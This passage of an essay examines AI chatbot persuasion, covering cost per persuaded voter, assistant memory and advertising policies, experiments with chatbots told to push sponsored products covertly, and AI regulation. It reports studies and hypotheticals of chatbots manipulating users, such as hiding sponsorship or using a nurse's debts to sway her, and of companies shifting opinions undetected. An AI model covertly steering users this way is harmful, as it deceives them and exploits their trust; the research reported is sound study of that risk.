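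Mercier expected any advantage AI gives persuaders to come from personalisation. His example was the philosopher Peter Singer, who would convince more readers if he could answer each one's objections in person. The experiments support this prediction for conversation, but stored data added little. Mercier also pointed out a disadvantage of tailoring that experiments on individuals can't measure. People pass on arguments that convinced them, but an argument written for one person may not work on that person's friends, so a message that works on most people can spread further.

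Researchers on the large British experiments see the same obstacle. According to LSE, they note that conversational AI is most persuasive when people stay engaged with dense arguments, which may be especially hard to achieve outside a study.

### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated what this attention costs. In the first experiment, 5,198 people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watched a teacher make the case in a three-minute video, or watched an unrelated video. Claude and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later. In a second experiment on three issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer version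 of Claude.

To find an audience, the researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If one in 20 people permanently changes their mind, the cost per persuaded voter is $74. Offering people $1 to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific reduced it to $48. Chen and colleagues estimated $100 for video advertisements on YouTube. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, from the version published in a journal.

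The chatbots' advantage depends on how much of the survey effect is assumed to carry over to everyday use. People in a survey have to watch the video, while people on YouTube can look away. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive on YouTube, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1% for the advertisements and made no reduction for the chatbots. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

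| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisements | Chatbots with no reduction | Chatbots with the same reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $48–74 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $48–74 | $340–530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $48–74 | $80–120 |

Chatbots are cheaper than advertisements only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of the effect measured in experiments when they are in everyday use. It is fair to discount advertisements more than chatbots, because a person who types replies must be paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that Prolific participants engaged more readily or were easier to persuade than people recruited through Meta, so chatbots should lose some of their effect too. Based on the experts' median estimate, a campaign should still buy advertisements.

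Chatbots were also hard to scale up. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, fewer than 1% wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the offer to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

### Opponents and settled opinions

A campaign's rivals can buy the same tools. If two parties each persuade 5% of undecided voters, neither gains an advantage from the money it spent. Mercier argues similarly that if AI makes misleading news stories more appealing, it can do the same for accurate ones, which already reach far more people.

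Settled opinions also limit what a campaign can gain. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice, although it describes the newer results for AI conversation as on a different scale. In the contest between AI models and debaters, almost half of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. Many of them had probably thought little about the policy before, which is less often true of a choice between two well-known candidates.

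These limits matter less when the man with the broken boiler asks his assistant about a loan. He started the conversation, and he has no settled opinion about borrowing £4,000 at 19%. Rival lenders can advertise elsewhere, but they aren't part of the conversation.

### When the user starts the conversation

In Chen and colleagues' estimate, recruitment accounts for $3.63 of the $3.68 cost per conversation. If a user raises the subject unprompted, the assistant's owner pays only the remaining 5 cents. That is $1 per persuaded voter if the full survey effect survives, or about $7 if 14% of it does. But the owner can't rely on users to raise the subject, and an assistant that kept bringing up an election during unrelated requests would soon annoy them.

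Mercier's account of what does change minds fits assistants rather well. He described a meaningful discussion, repeated many times, in which both sides exchange arguments and the listener has no reason to distrust the speaker. He doubted that anyone could do this at scale. An assistant with a billion users holds such discussions every day, so the remaining doubt is whether users have reason to distrust it.

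People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments about matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their opinions more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in trying to change an AI's mind, because they think its position is fixed or that it has no real opinion.

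The effect may be limited to subjects that people care little about. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, Claude introduced itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others, and the difference in persuasion was almost exactly zero. The margin of error rules out a difference larger than about a fifth of the total effect. People who feel strongly about immigration may defend their opinion whether they think they are talking to an AI or a human.

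Conversations with assistants are also private. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who told her employer's AI system about her burnout, her divorce and her debts. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at reduced pay, and she asks the AI whether to take them. If the AI used her debts to persuade her to accept, no journalist or watchdog would see the reply, whereas critics and competitors can see a misleading billboard.

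The owner, however, can see all of these conversations and refine whatever works. It can also try again the next week if one argument fails, whereas a political campaign usually gets one short contact with a voter.

### What companies do with conversations

The largest AI assistants now remember information from past conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past chats, beyond the details the user had asked it to save. Google gave Gemini a similar feature that August and switched it on by default. Meta AI remembers details from its conversations and, in some countries, draws on users' Facebook and Instagram profiles.

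A user who switches off memory stops the assistant from using past chats but may still contribute to pooled data through training. OpenAI's policy allows it to train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' conversations by default. Google's and Meta's policies also allow them to use conversations to improve their models. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates a reply in it, according to its help pages. Rated conversations are some of the most useful records because they include outcome data.

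Companies have made different decisions about advertising:

- Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Somebody who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The company excluded sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, and left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at first.
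- OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription, a plan that the newsletter *AI #152* also reported. The company said that it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. It can match them to the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, to past chats.
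- Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertisements.

If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT won't recommend a loan because the lender has paid, but the company could still learn which conversations lead to purchases. An advertising business has a strong reason to record this, because advertisers want to know whether their spending produced sales. Meta already has years of such records from its other products and can now connect them with what people tell its AI.

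### Advertisements woven into the answer

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the practice OpenAI says it will avoid. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and put advertisements inside its replies. The system assigned each request to one of 576 topics and picked one of ten products for that topic at random, to imitate an auction among advertisers. It also inferred the user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, and instructed the model to work the product into its answer in a way that suited the user.

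The researchers divided 179 participants among a chatbot without advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements and one that disclosed its advertisements. Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants did not notice any advertisements. Many saw that the chatbot mentioned products but did not think of this as advertising. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the advertisements instead.

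People rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements, perhaps because a reply that names a particular product seems more useful than a general one. When the advertisements were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, and those who learned about the practice called it manipulative. This supports Simon and Mercier's view that people become suspicious once they see a motive, but half of the participants did not see the motive even with a label. The experiment measured perceptions and trust, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have bought the products.

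In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search page with sponsored books near the top, and others talked to one of five leading models. The detection score in the table is the share of the books people named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

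| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Picking at random would have produced 20%. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, which raised their share by another 34 percentage points. The results were similar for all five models.

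The warning and labels reduced the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The true reduction could be up to about 12 points, but even then most of the effect would remain. Labels worked much better in the DISARM experiment, perhaps because that chatbot was promoting something harmful. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as good as the others and people lost little by ignoring the label.

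The chatbot was less effective when it hid its intent. Per 100 people, the openly persuasive chatbot produced 39 more sponsored choices than the search page, and 22 people noticed a bias. The covert chatbot produced 18 more than the search page, and 15 people noticed. A company that hid its intent to avoid being caught would therefore make fewer sales for each customer who noticed a bias.

When the researchers offered participants $1 in place of the book they had chosen, only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The experiment therefore mainly shows how easily a chatbot can steer choices that hardly matter to people. Salvi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the chatbots created real interest, since people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books as often as the rest did. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored,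 the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

The chatbots achieved this without being trained on records of sales and returns, which a real bookseller would have.

### Whether influence is already happening at scale

According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, found little evidence that AI-generated content is manipulating people at scale, but such content is hard to detect in practice, which makes evidence difficult to gather.

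Outside researchers could miss a shift in opinion that the company running an assistant can measure. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. A researcher who surveys 1,000 users of the assistant and 1,000 comparable non-users has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points. A company that gives two versions of the assistant to a million users each has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.1 points, provided it measures their opinions. The researcher also can't assign people at random. A company could therefore shift its users' opinions by 1 point and know that it had done so, without an ordinary survey detecting the change. The report's finding makes very large effects less likely but provides little evidence about small ones.

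### What binds the providers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. For manipulative techniques, the ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban almost certainly doesn't cover a chatbot that pushes sponsored e-books, but it might cover one that used information about a person's debts to sell them a ruinous loan.

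The article restricts what a system does to people and doesn't mention pooled outcome data, but it can still apply to a system trained on such data. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system may pick up manipulative techniques during training without anyone intending it, including through reinforcement learning from human feedback. But if the records show that people borrow more when they see the monthly payment first, an assistant that opens with the true monthly payment deceives nobody and is probably within the law. Harm is also hard to prove when it appears late, as with products whose early appeal hides their faults, or when millions of people each lose a little.

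American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break. An earlier draft would also have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use. Legislators removed this requirement, which would have limited some uses of engagement data, before the bill passed. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots restricts the use of users' messages to choose or customise advertisements. The law covers personal data in one kind of product, but a company could still learn from all its users which replies keep people talking.

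Persuasion used to be one of the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tested for before releasing a model. Chen and colleagues criticised those tests for relying mainly on how persuasive raters found a message. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The campaigning restrictions apply to customers. The rules for model behaviour forbid ChatGPT to pursue an agenda of its own, but they cover only how it should answer and don't limit which records of users' responses OpenAI may train on.

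Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. According to King, the threshold is exploratory and covers models that somebody could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Because it applies to a model's capabilities, it would account for pooled outcome data only if DeepMind tested the model together with whatever the data had added to it. For example, testing the smallest Llama model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments without the reward model would have missed a third of the persuasive effect.
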